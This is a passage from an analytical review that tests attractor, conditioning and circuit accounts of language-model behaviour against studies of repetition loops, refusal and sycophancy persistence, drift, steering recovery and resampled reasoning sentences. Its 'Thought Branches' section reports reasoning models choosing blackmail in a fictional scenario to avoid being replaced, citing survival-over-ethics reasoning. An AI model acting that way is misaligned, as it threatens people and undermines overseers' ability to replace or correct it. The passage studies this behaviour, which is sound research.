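Farid's explanation is that the controllers act on the random draw, while the trap is stored in the context. This makes sense for the controller that raised the temperature, because the repeated sentences stayed in the text and kept affecting later tokens. It is less convincing for the controller that deleted the repeated sentences, because the low temperature was probably enough to produce another repetitive passage from the remaining text. He suggests that future controllers edit the key-value cache or steer the activations, which would also be closer to the pushes Kelly has in mind.

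### A barrier made of logits

Farid's loops have much of what Kelly hopes to find in a mode. They resist disturbance, and this resistance is measurable and grows the longer the model has been in the loop. But we can calculate all of this from the probability of the next token given the text. The text also records how many cycles have passed, so no other memory is needed for the resistance to grow. In this case at least, conditioning can express how hard it is to leave a pattern, contrary to Kelly's stronger claim.

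Farid's weaker claim has better support. He also tried a simplified model that describes each loop by its initial barrier, its ceiling and how fast it approaches the ceiling, plus one constant for each language model. For periods of 4 to 256 cycles, its predictions of T½ differed from the full calculation by a median of 9% to 25%. A few numbers can therefore replace thousands of logits with a moderate loss of accuracy, which is what we would want from a law about slow variables.

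However, Farid had to read the three numbers for each loop from that loop's own logits. The law would be more independent of the next-token probabilities if we could predict the ceiling from something simpler, such as model size and the length of the repeated sentence. Larger Pythia models have higher ceilings, which suggests that this might be possible, but the figures are medians over loops that vary a good deal.

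Loops also differ from modes because one unusual token is enough to leave an exact loop, whereas a model can replace "sorry" with "I regret" and still be apologising. To calculate the chance of leaving an apologetic mode, we would have to add up the probabilities of a vast number of texts, and a single logit gap wouldn't necessarily dominate the total. Farid's derivation therefore doesn't show whether apologies follow a similar law. He also didn't measure how hard a loop is to enter, so his results give no value for Kelly's asymmetry coefficient.

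A looser form of repetition occurs when a model paraphrases a text, then keeps paraphrasing the result. Farid cites a 2025 study by Wang and others (not the group that found the GPT-2 circuit) in which the texts settled into a cycle of two versions, even with random sampling. If the model receives only the latest version each round, its state can recur exactly, which never happens in an ordinary reply. This makes the cycle a good candidate for an attractor.

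Conditioning offers a simple explanation of the same cycle. If B is the model's most probable paraphrase of A, then A is likely to rank high among its paraphrases of B. Since a paraphrase is supposed to differ from the original, the model can't just repeat A, so the shortest cycle has two steps. An experimenter who prefers to describe the cycle as a basin could measure how much of a version must be rewritten before the model settles into a different pair. If the amount were similar for many texts, that would be a useful regularity, but it too could result from how the model ranks paraphrases.

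### Refusals that follow refusals

Conversations can have habits of this looser kind. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, using six sets of questions. They counted any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. For each set and model, they built 100 conversations with similar questions next to each other, and marked whether each answer showed the behaviour being tested. The marking relied on key phrases or matching answers, and was wrong in about 6.5% of the cases they checked by hand.

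The measure of persistence is the probability that a behaviour continues at the next turn if it is present, plus the probability that it stays absent if it is absent. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. On one of the refusal sets, the models refused again 90% of the time after refusing and complied again 67% of the time after complying. The sum is therefore 1.57, which means that a refusal was 57 percentage points more likely after refusing than after complying.

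The researchers also averaged the residual stream at the first token of the answers that showed a behaviour, did the same for those that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. A wide angle means the model's internal states differ clearly in the two cases. Over the 18 combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation between persistence and angle was 0.78.

| Behaviour and question set | Angle, range over models | Persistence, similar questions together | Persistence, shuffled questions | Persistence, same question after different histories |
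|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 43–67° | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 34–54° | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, hesitant user who is right | 15–28° | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, confident user who is wrong | 23–28° | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 10–12° | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 6–14° | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

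The last column is for Llama alone, while the other persistence figures are averages over the three models.

Simhi and colleagues describe the model as caught in a geometric trap, where the gap between the two internal states helps keep it in place. The results from shuffled conversations count against this trajectory reading. Shuffling the questions left the angles almost unchanged but removed most of the persistence, which suggests that a wide gap alone is not enough to hold a model in place. The researchers conclude that the trap depends on a coherent conversation, and they acknowledge that a correlation doesn't show causation.

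A simpler explanation is that similar questions get similar answers. A run of questions about weapons would produce a run of refusals even if earlier turns had no effect on later ones, and shuffling would break up the run. To check this, the researchers compared Llama's responses to the same questions just after it had shown a behaviour and just after it had not. Persistence was still above 1 in every set, so earlier turns do have an effect. But persistence of refusal was much lower than in the main experiment, where it had probably come mostly from the similarity of neighbouring questions. The check used only one model and a pool of 200 questions for each set.

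The movements between states don't fit the idea of a trap very well either. When a model switched from refusing to answering on SORRY-Bench, its internal state turned through 94% of the angle between the two averages. On TriviaQA, where habits were weakest, a switch from wrong answers to right ones covered only 48%. If an incomplete turn meant that the old state still influenced the model, we would expect the turn to be more complete on TriviaQA than on SORRY-Bench.

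The remaining persistence is compatible with explanations based on either conditioning or circuits. Earlier refusals are in the context and make another refusal more probable, and a mechanist can add that refusal has a clear direction in activation space. In the experiment, the turns two and three steps back still had some influence beyond what the last turn's label captured, so the two-state description isn't quite closed.

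### How long a model holds out

Two of the question sets concern sycophancy. In one, a user confidently gives a wrong answer and asks the model to agree. After resisting one such user, the models resisted the next 89% of the time, so a run of resistance would last nine questions on average. After giving in, they gave in again only 25% of the time, so a run of agreement would last 1.3 questions. This kind of sycophancy was hard to enter and easy to leave, the reverse of what Kelly expects from a basin. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 showed almost no persistence here, with sums of 1.05 and 0.99. In the other set, where the user was hesitant but right, their sums were 1.23 and 1.40.

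These conversations change the question at every turn. The sycophancy studies that Kelly cites instead follow one stance, counting the turns until the model first gives way and the number of times it later reverses. Neither count is enough to show a threshold. If a model has a 20% chance of giving way at each turn, it will first give way at turn five on average, and it will then appear to collapse suddenly. To find out whether holding out strengthens the stance, researchers would have to report how often the model gives way at each turn, counting only conversations in which it has not yet done so. If that rate fell from turn to turn, the stance would be getting harder to break, though the cause could be the model's earlier refusals, which stay in the context.

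### Drift that levels off

Over a long conversation, a model may also move gradually away from its instructions. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, asked whether this drift goes on growing. At each turn they compared the next-token probabilities of a test model, q, with those of GPT-4.1, p, which they treated as a model that keeps to the goal. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

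D = Σ q(v) · log [q(v)/p(v)], with the sum over all tokens v

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

In one task, models rewrote a passage in exactly three bullet points and a formal academic tone, while later messages asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. Over eight turns, the divergence for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fluctuated around a steady level. To see whether something was pulling it back, the researchers fitted the change from one turn to the next with

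D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

If b is negative, the value tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. Dongre and colleagues take this as evidence of a restoring force, with an equilibrium at −a/b. This appears to measure a basin directly.

However, random numbers produce the same result through regression to the mean. If you roll a six with a die, your next roll will be 2.5 lower on average, though nothing pulls the die back towards the middle. Suppose the divergence at each turn is a fixed average μ plus noise that is independent of earlier turns. The expected value at the next turn is then μ whatever the current value D(t), so the expected change is μ − D(t). The fitted line has a slope of −1, and its "equilibrium" is the average μ.

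If there were a basin, by contrast, a model that had drifted would take several turns to return, so part of its deviation would carry over from each turn to the next. If a fraction φ carries over, the slope is φ − 1, which lies between −1 and 0. The fitted slopes were as follows.

| Model | Slope without reminders | Slope with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | −1.01 |
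| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | −2.44 |

Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1, the value for noise without memory, and none is clearly between −1 and 0. The slope of −2.44 contradicts the idea of an equilibrium, because it implies that each deviation changes sign and grows by 44% at the next turn. The most likely reason for such odd values is that an eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes to fit.

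In another task, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Reminding them of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's scores for keeping to the goal by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. In the rewriting task, the fitted equilibrium with reminders fell for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B, although the researchers describe a consistent fall.

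These results are evidence against drift that grows without limit, at least over a few turns, but they don't favour one account over another. The instructions remain in the context, so conditioning gives no reason to expect unlimited drift, and a reminder only adds more text for the model to condition on. To test for a real restoring force, researchers could replace one reply with a version that ignores the instructions and see whether the divergence returns to normal at once or over several turns.

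### Getting back on topic under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families to explain how to do various things. While a model answered, they used features from a sparse autoencoder to steer it towards an unrelated subject at every token. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the attempts and identified replies in which the model explicitly started again.

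In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards the topic of human body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, which scored 75 but still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Such recoveries were uncommon. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8% of all replies. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each improved in less than 1% of replies. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Steering with vectors made from Wikipedia text gave a similar improvement rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on the sparse autoencoder. McKenzie and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture or training. They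 also counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a smaller model that drifted back to the subject without comment.

On the trajectory reading, answering the question is a stable mode, and the model returns to it even while the steering continues. Restarts were most frequent slightly below the chosen steering strength and rarer at weaker and stronger settings. This seems to fit the trajectory reading, but we would expect it on any account, since weak steering leaves nothing to correct and strong steering garbles the text. A stable mode should also produce returns to the subject without an explicit restart, which a relevance score for each sentence could detect.

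Conditioning explains the moment of correction well. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself 2% to 3% of the time, and about 50% of those corrections succeeded. Off-topic text is thus enough to prompt a correction, and steering makes one less likely. Telling the model in the prompt to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%.

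McKenzie and colleagues compared text that followed a natural correction with text that followed an on-topic opening of the same length that they had supplied. Steering continued in both cases. The improvement over replies with no such opening was 2.1 times as large after a natural correction as after a supplied opening. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for only about half of the recovery, and they regard the rest as the main thing left to explain.

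This result rules out an explanation based on recent on-topic words alone, but the model conditions on the whole context. A corrected reply also contains the failed attempt and the sentence rejecting it, and both could make the unwanted subject less probable. The replies that recover may also be those in which steering happened to have less effect. Finally, the failed attempt left steered keys and values in the cache, which may have affected the later text. Researchers could investigate the effects of the earlier text and the cache by giving a steered model the complete transcript with a rebuilt cache, and then removing the failed attempt.

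There is also evidence for the circuit reading. McKenzie and colleagues searched for features that responded differently to matching and mismatched pairs of questions and answers, and found 26. When they set all 26 to zero during steering, the restart rate fell by a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while first attempts scored about the same as before. Disabling randomly chosen features caused no reduction. On prompts not used in the search, disabling the 26 reduced recoveries by 30% to 45%.

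In replies where the model recovered, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in ordinary replies, and their activity declined once the correction began. McKenzie and colleagues avoid calling them off-topic detectors because about half of them were more active on matching answers. They also don't claim to have found a complete circuit, and most restarts still occurred after the ablation. Another experiment suggests that recovery involves more than producing the right phrase. After training on artificial examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often but was no more likely to improve.

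### Which account predicted what

The ablation result is the only observation here that just one account, the mechanistic one, would lead us to expect. If specific components detect a mismatch between question and answer, disabling them should reduce corrections, and disabling random components shouldn't. Explanations based on conditioning or trajectory dynamics are compatible with this result but give no reason to expect it. However, a mechanist couldn't have predicted the size of the reduction, so the result supports the search for mechanisms more than it supports any particular circuit.

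Farid's straight lines follow from a sampling rule that everyone accepts, so they don't help us choose between the accounts. We would expect growing barriers and repeated refusals if a model's own text makes more of the same text probable, but Kelly's account predicts them too. The unexplained half of Llama's recovery under steering is the best candidate for an observation specific to trajectories. It would support Kelly's account only if it remained after a comparison with the full text and a rebuilt cache, and if a law about modes predicted its size.

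## Experiments on paths through layers and reasoning steps

Repetition loops, repeated refusals and recoveries under steering all happen over the course of generating text. Researchers have also followed the residual stream from layer to layer, and divided chains of reasoning into steps to find where the answer is decided. In each case, we can ask whether describing the path helps us predict or control behaviour better than describing a single state or a circuit.

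### Attention as retrieval from memory

Hopfield networks provide a direct mathematical link between attention and attractors. In 2020, Ramsauer and colleagues studied a version whose states are vectors of ordinary numbers instead of neurons that are on or off. If the stored patterns are x₁ to x_n and the present state is ξ, the next state is

ξ(new) = Σ w(i)·x(i), with w(i) = exp(β·x(i)·ξ) / Σ exp(β·x(j)·ξ)

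Here x(i)·ξ measures how well the state matches pattern i, and β sets how strongly the network weights the best match over the others. This is the formula for attention, with the state as the query and the patterns as both keys and values.

Whether such a network has separate basins depends on β. Suppose it stores two patterns of length 1 at right angles, A and B, and starts at 0.8A + 0.6B. If β is 20, one update gives weights of 98% for A and 2% for B, and a second gives almost pure A. If β is 1, the weights are 55% and 45% after one update, and they approach an even mixture as the updates continue. For these two patterns, every starting point leads to the even mixture when β is below 2, and there are two attractors, one on the side of each pattern, when β is above 2.

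Each layer of a transformer performs the update once rather than repeating it until it settles, and the next layer has different weights and therefore different patterns. So the equivalence accurately describes one attention step but doesn't show that the path through the layers has attractors.

Some experimental models do repeat their layers. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four models that run the same block of layers over and over. In three of them the residual stream soon settled, with a separate fixed point for each layer, so the state went through the same cycle on every pass. The fourth, Ouro 1.4B, kept drifting. In untrained test models, stability required feeding the original input back in at every pass. Part of the reason is visible in a linear approximation,

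x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e

where x(t) is the state after t passes, e is the original input, and A and B are matrices. Deviations die out if A's spectral radius, the factor by which a deviation eventually grows or shrinks per pass, is below 1. In a Llama model converted to use a loop it was 0.48, so by this approximation five passes would reduce a deviation to about 3% of its size.

Blayney and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that unstable models fail when they run for more passes than in training. Here, the stability of a path helps predict behaviour, but ordinary language models lack the repetition that produces these fixed points.

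### Tokens that cluster over the layers

Other mathematical results concern the vectors of all the tokens at once. As Farid explains, in 2023 Geshkovski and colleagues modelled tokens as points on a sphere, with attention pulling each point towards a weighted average of the others. They proved that, for many choices of weights, the points gather into clusters as depth increases, and that in the simplest cases they form a single cluster. In 2024 they proved that several clusters can remain separate for an exponentially long time before they merge.

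Two tokens on a circle show how this happens. If the angle between them is δ, the simplest version of the model gives

dδ/dt = −2·sin δ / (1 + exp(β·(1 − cos δ)))

where t stands for depth. If β is zero, tokens that start at right angles are about 40° apart after one unit of depth and 15° apart after two. If β is 10, they begin to approach each other about 11,000 times more slowly, because each attends almost entirely to itself. Two equally large clusters obey the same equation.

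Such a long-lasting but impermanent state resembles what Kelly is looking for, but the model is heavily simplified. It has no feed-forward blocks, uses much simpler weights than the learned ones, and allows unlimited depth. It also lets every token attend to every other, whereas tokens in a language model attend only to themselves and earlier ones. In 2024, Karagodin and colleagues added this restriction and still proved convergence to a single cluster, provided that attention passes on the tokens' vectors unchanged. The clusters also persist across layers rather than across generated tokens, so they are not evidence of lasting modes.

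Farid checked the prediction on GPT-2 with 20 prompts. He scaled every token's vector to length 1, averaged them, and measured the length of the average. This length is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are scattered. With random weights, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

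The theory therefore describes the untrained network much better than the trained one. But the measurement can't rule out clusters in trained GPT-2. Two equal clusters 60° apart would score 0.87, and so might tokens that share one large component but otherwise differ.

Training also changes how layers respond to small disturbances. In Pythia-70M, Farid measured how much each layer amplifies a disturbance in its most sensitive direction, beyond the general growth of the residual stream. The average factor rose from about 2 before training to about 10 after. The sensitive directions of successive layers also became less aligned, so the network as a whole amplified disturbances far less than these factors would suggest. This is evidence against the idea that trained layers pull the state back after every disturbance, although they could still do so in some directions.

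### Recovery between layers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts looked for such a pull in Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the residual stream at every layer for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and found the plane in which it varied most. They then ran the model on a single sentence, moved the residual stream's state to points on a grid in this plane, and followed it through the remaining layers. The state returned fairly close to its normal path after moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far from it after moves at layer 0.

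Moves at layer 31 had even more drastic effects, but that is the last of the model's 32 layers, so the model had almost no processing left in which to recover. The abstract describes the attractor-like behaviour as occurring in the "lower layers", which does not fit the failure at layer 0 or the recovery at layer 23.

The choice of plane also limits what can be concluded from the recovery. Fernando and Guitchounts pooled the states from all layers before finding the main directions, and different passages followed much the same path through the resulting plane. Its axes therefore probably distinguish layers better than texts. A state that returns to the path has the usual position for its layer in two of 4,096 dimensions, but it may not have recovered the information the model needs for that sentence. A better test would measure, across many sentences, whether the model still predicts the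 same next token after disturbances that change the meaning.

### Classifying a path

The case for paths through layers is stronger when the aim is to predict whether an answer is correct. Damirchi and colleagues gave models a question with one candidate answer at a time and recorded the residual stream for every token and layer. They then subtracted each layer's state from the next. If h(t, ℓ) is the state of token t at layer ℓ, the displacement is

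d(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ+1) − h(t, ℓ)

The subtraction was meant to remove what stays constant, such as the identity of the word, and leave what each layer contributes. A small LSTM processed all the displacements in order and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Simple measures of the path, such as its speed or curvature, had not worked consistently.

The baseline was a linear probe on the model's middle layer. The researchers trained each classifier on one set of questions and tested it on eight others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the LSTM's average accuracy on unfamiliar question sets was 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points higher than the probe's for each of eight training sets. For three of the training sets, they also tried an LSTM on the states themselves.

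| Training set | Linear probe, one layer | LSTM, states | LSTM, displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

The states did better than the displacements in two of the three cases, so the table does not show a general advantage for displacements. Much of the gain over the probe may come from using a more powerful classifier with access to every layer. Two further comparisons isolate the value of the path more clearly. With only one layer as input, the LSTM was about as accurate as the probe. A different classifier that received all the displacements without their order did about 4 to 6 points worse than the LSTM. Both the range of layers and the order therefore seem to help.

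The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. This result is odd enough to need checking.

Even if the gains hold up, the later part of a path adds no information to the earlier part. Each layer is a fixed function, so the states of all the tokens at one layer determine their states at every later layer. The path can only make the information easier for a small classifier to use. That is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't explain why the model got an answer right. Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the features their classifier learns remain implicit. They suggest intervening on particular heads to find which affect the classifier's score, which would use the path to find a mechanism. Their experiments also used supplied answers, so they don't show whether the method can detect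 a mistake in reasoning that a model writes itself.

### Differences between subjects

A path can also consist of the final-layer states of successive generated tokens. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) used two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to compare over 25,000 such paths from chains of reasoning in law, science, coding and mathematics. For law, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. It hardly changed for science (237 and 235) and was 501 in both models for mathematics. For coding, the paths separated more clearly into groups in the larger model.

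Anderson calls these changes phase transitions, but two models are not enough to show a transition. The smaller model was from Llama 3 and the larger one from Llama 3.1, so they differed in training as well as size. The repeated value of 501 could be a coincidence or a ceiling in the measurement. If it is a ceiling, the comparison for mathematics would mean little.

He also reports that successive steps tend to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.4 in every subject and at both sizes. He interprets this as oscillation. However, regression to the mean would give about −0.5 even for random states with no memory. If a fraction φ of each deviation carries over to the next token, the expected value is

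−(1 − φ)/2

so −0.4 corresponds to a φ of 0.2. On this simple model, only a fifth of a deviation would survive from one token to the next. That is unsurprising for the final layer, which prepares a prediction that changes with every word, but it makes the final layer a poor place to look for slow variables.

Anderson then tried to get answers without following the path. A trained network predicted the last state of a legal problem from its first state and the direction of the first step, and a second trained component converted the prediction into an answer. The answers were right for 63.6% of new examples, 10 percentage points better than the baselines. To the extent that this works, the beginning of the reasoning determines the end, and the steps in between matter less to the explanation.

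### Where an answer is decided

Researchers can find out which steps matter by stopping a model partway through a reply and letting it continue many times. In an early example, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At each token of a reply, they generated 30 continuations from every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten alternatives.

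For one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on it nearly always answered Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. If it had written "Robin" instead, the outcomes would have been completely different.

The calculation behind such a result is an average. If p(w) is the probability of the next token w, and q(w) is the share of continuations from w that end in a given answer, the probability of that answer just before the token is

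Q = Σ p(w)·q(w), with the sum over the alternatives

In an invented example, "Mia" has a probability of 40% as the next token, "Robin" 35%, and other names 25% together. All 30 continuations from "Mia" end in Mia Sara, all 30 from "Robin" end in Robin Tunney, and 12 of every 30 from the other names also end in Robin Tunney. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, therefore has a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 45%, compared with 40% for Mia Sara. But a model that always picks the most probable token will write "Mia", and the probability of Robin Tunney will drop from 45% to zero in one step.

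The researchers detected at least one such sudden change in 63% of replies when the task was to join the last letters of several names, in 27% to 43% on mathematics and general knowledge, in 7% on story writing, and in none on a simple coin puzzle. They studied only 30 examples per task, in a model that is now very old.

Anyone who sees Q settle near 0 or 1 might think of a basin, but Q has to end there, because by the end of the reply the model has either given the answer or not. If the model samples its text in the ordinary way, Q is also a martingale, even for a model that fails the stricter test used by Falck and colleagues, since Q concerns only the model's predictions about its own text. It follows that the average squared changes in Q over the whole reply add up to

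Q₀·(1 − Q₀)

where Q₀ is the value at the start. If Q₀ is 40%, the total is 0.24. Spread evenly over 144 sentences, this would allow a typical change of about 4 percentage points per sentence, so a single jump of 40 points would stand out. What we can learn from resampling is how a model distributes this fixed total over its text.

### The first tokens of a reply

Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base versions on harmful replies, one token at a time, and found that alignment training acts mainly on the first few tokens. When base models began with a typical refusal, they usually continued to refuse, even though they had received no safety training.

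Qi and colleagues also tried to extend the effect of training beyond the opening of a reply. They trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more likely to recover from a harmful opening. This matters to Kelly's distinction between a model that steers around a basin and one whose basin is flat, because it shows that developers can train recovery directly. The training changed the probabilities of tokens that follow a harmful opening, so the improvement is easy to describe as conditioning. One could also call it a flatter basin, but the method did not depend on measuring one.

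### Resampling whole sentences

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and most single tokens tell us little about its reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the importance of whole sentences by resampling them. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with those from continuations where the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning instead. They defined the sentence's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers.

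A more obvious method is to interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer. By that measure, sentences containing calculations mattered most. Resampling gave more weight to sentences that state a plan or express doubt about earlier work. In one problem the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. It began by planning to count four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal ones. Once it has this plan, "5 × 4 = 20" follows almost automatically, so removing that sentence would change little, because the model would soon write it again. (The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary.)

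Bogdan and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often plans and expressions of doubt. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones. But the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences in the resampling experiments. The effects of blocking all attention to a sentence correlated with the resampling results at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. We expect some disagreement, since blocking attention measures only direct effects, but these results don't yet identify a circuit for planning.

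Because models rewrite what researchers remove, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures a sentence's resilience, defined as the number of times researchers had to resample before its content stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. The paper tests four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Plans to use the victim's secret were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

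Explanations based on a model's stated beliefs can therefore mislead. A reader might take the sentence about survival as the reason for the blackmail, when the model would usually have done the same without it. Self-preservation may still have played a part, because the prompt stayed the same and could have influenced the plan without the model ever mentioning survival.

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of steering a model by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or another context, had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point, as one of many samples, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The difference was smaller in the text just after the insertion, where 67% of the model's own sentences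 changed the plan, compared with 62% to 65% of the others.

Kelly's test would push a model with steering vectors, which may be as unnatural for the model as a sentence written by hand. If the model ignores or corrects an unnatural push, a mode will look harder to leave than it is. Researchers could instead choose a sentence from the model's own samples and measure the push by how rare that sentence is. A sentence that appears once in 50 samples would count as a push of log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Pushes into and out of a mode would then be measured in the same unit, based entirely on the model's own probabilities.

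### Whether sentences need basins

Resilience, the return of a plan after researchers remove it, can occur even if nothing pulls the model back to the plan like a marble to the bottom of a dip. The text before the removed sentence is still there, and whatever made the plan probable the first time can do so again. If each of the next ten sentences independently has a 20% chance of stating the plan, it will reappear at least once 89% of the time.

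Influence can also build up without a threshold. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved its first sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many small decisions toward one answer. These included whether to reconsider, as "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint than without. The hint's effect lasted after it was removed because the biased sentences were still in the text.

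These experiments make sentences the best-supported intermediate description of reasoning so far. They show through direct intervention that removing or replacing some sentences changes the outcome far more than removing or replacing others. Sentences are also close to the right level of detail by the standard of proportionality, since what matters in these tests is whether the meaning changes, though the researchers judged this with an automatic measure of similarity. The support is strongest for mathematics problems and staged decisions, where each reply ends in a result that is easy to classify. A mode such as formality has no final answer, so researchers would need to choose another outcome to measure.

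There is only partial evidence that sentences meet the standard of closure. In an experiment from the same paper, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. The researchers grouped the sentences of its reasoning by meaning and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind. Sentences of the same kind had similar effects across many chains of reasoning. For example, calling a candidate overqualified lowered the chance. However, the researchers formed the groups separately for each CV, and they did not test whether a sequence of groups predicts the next group as well as the full text does.

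If researchers remove a plan and don't steer the model, the text already determines how often the model returns to that plan. A useful theory of basins would have to predict that rate from a few properties of the plan, such as its type and how long the model had followed it, across texts that differ in every other way.
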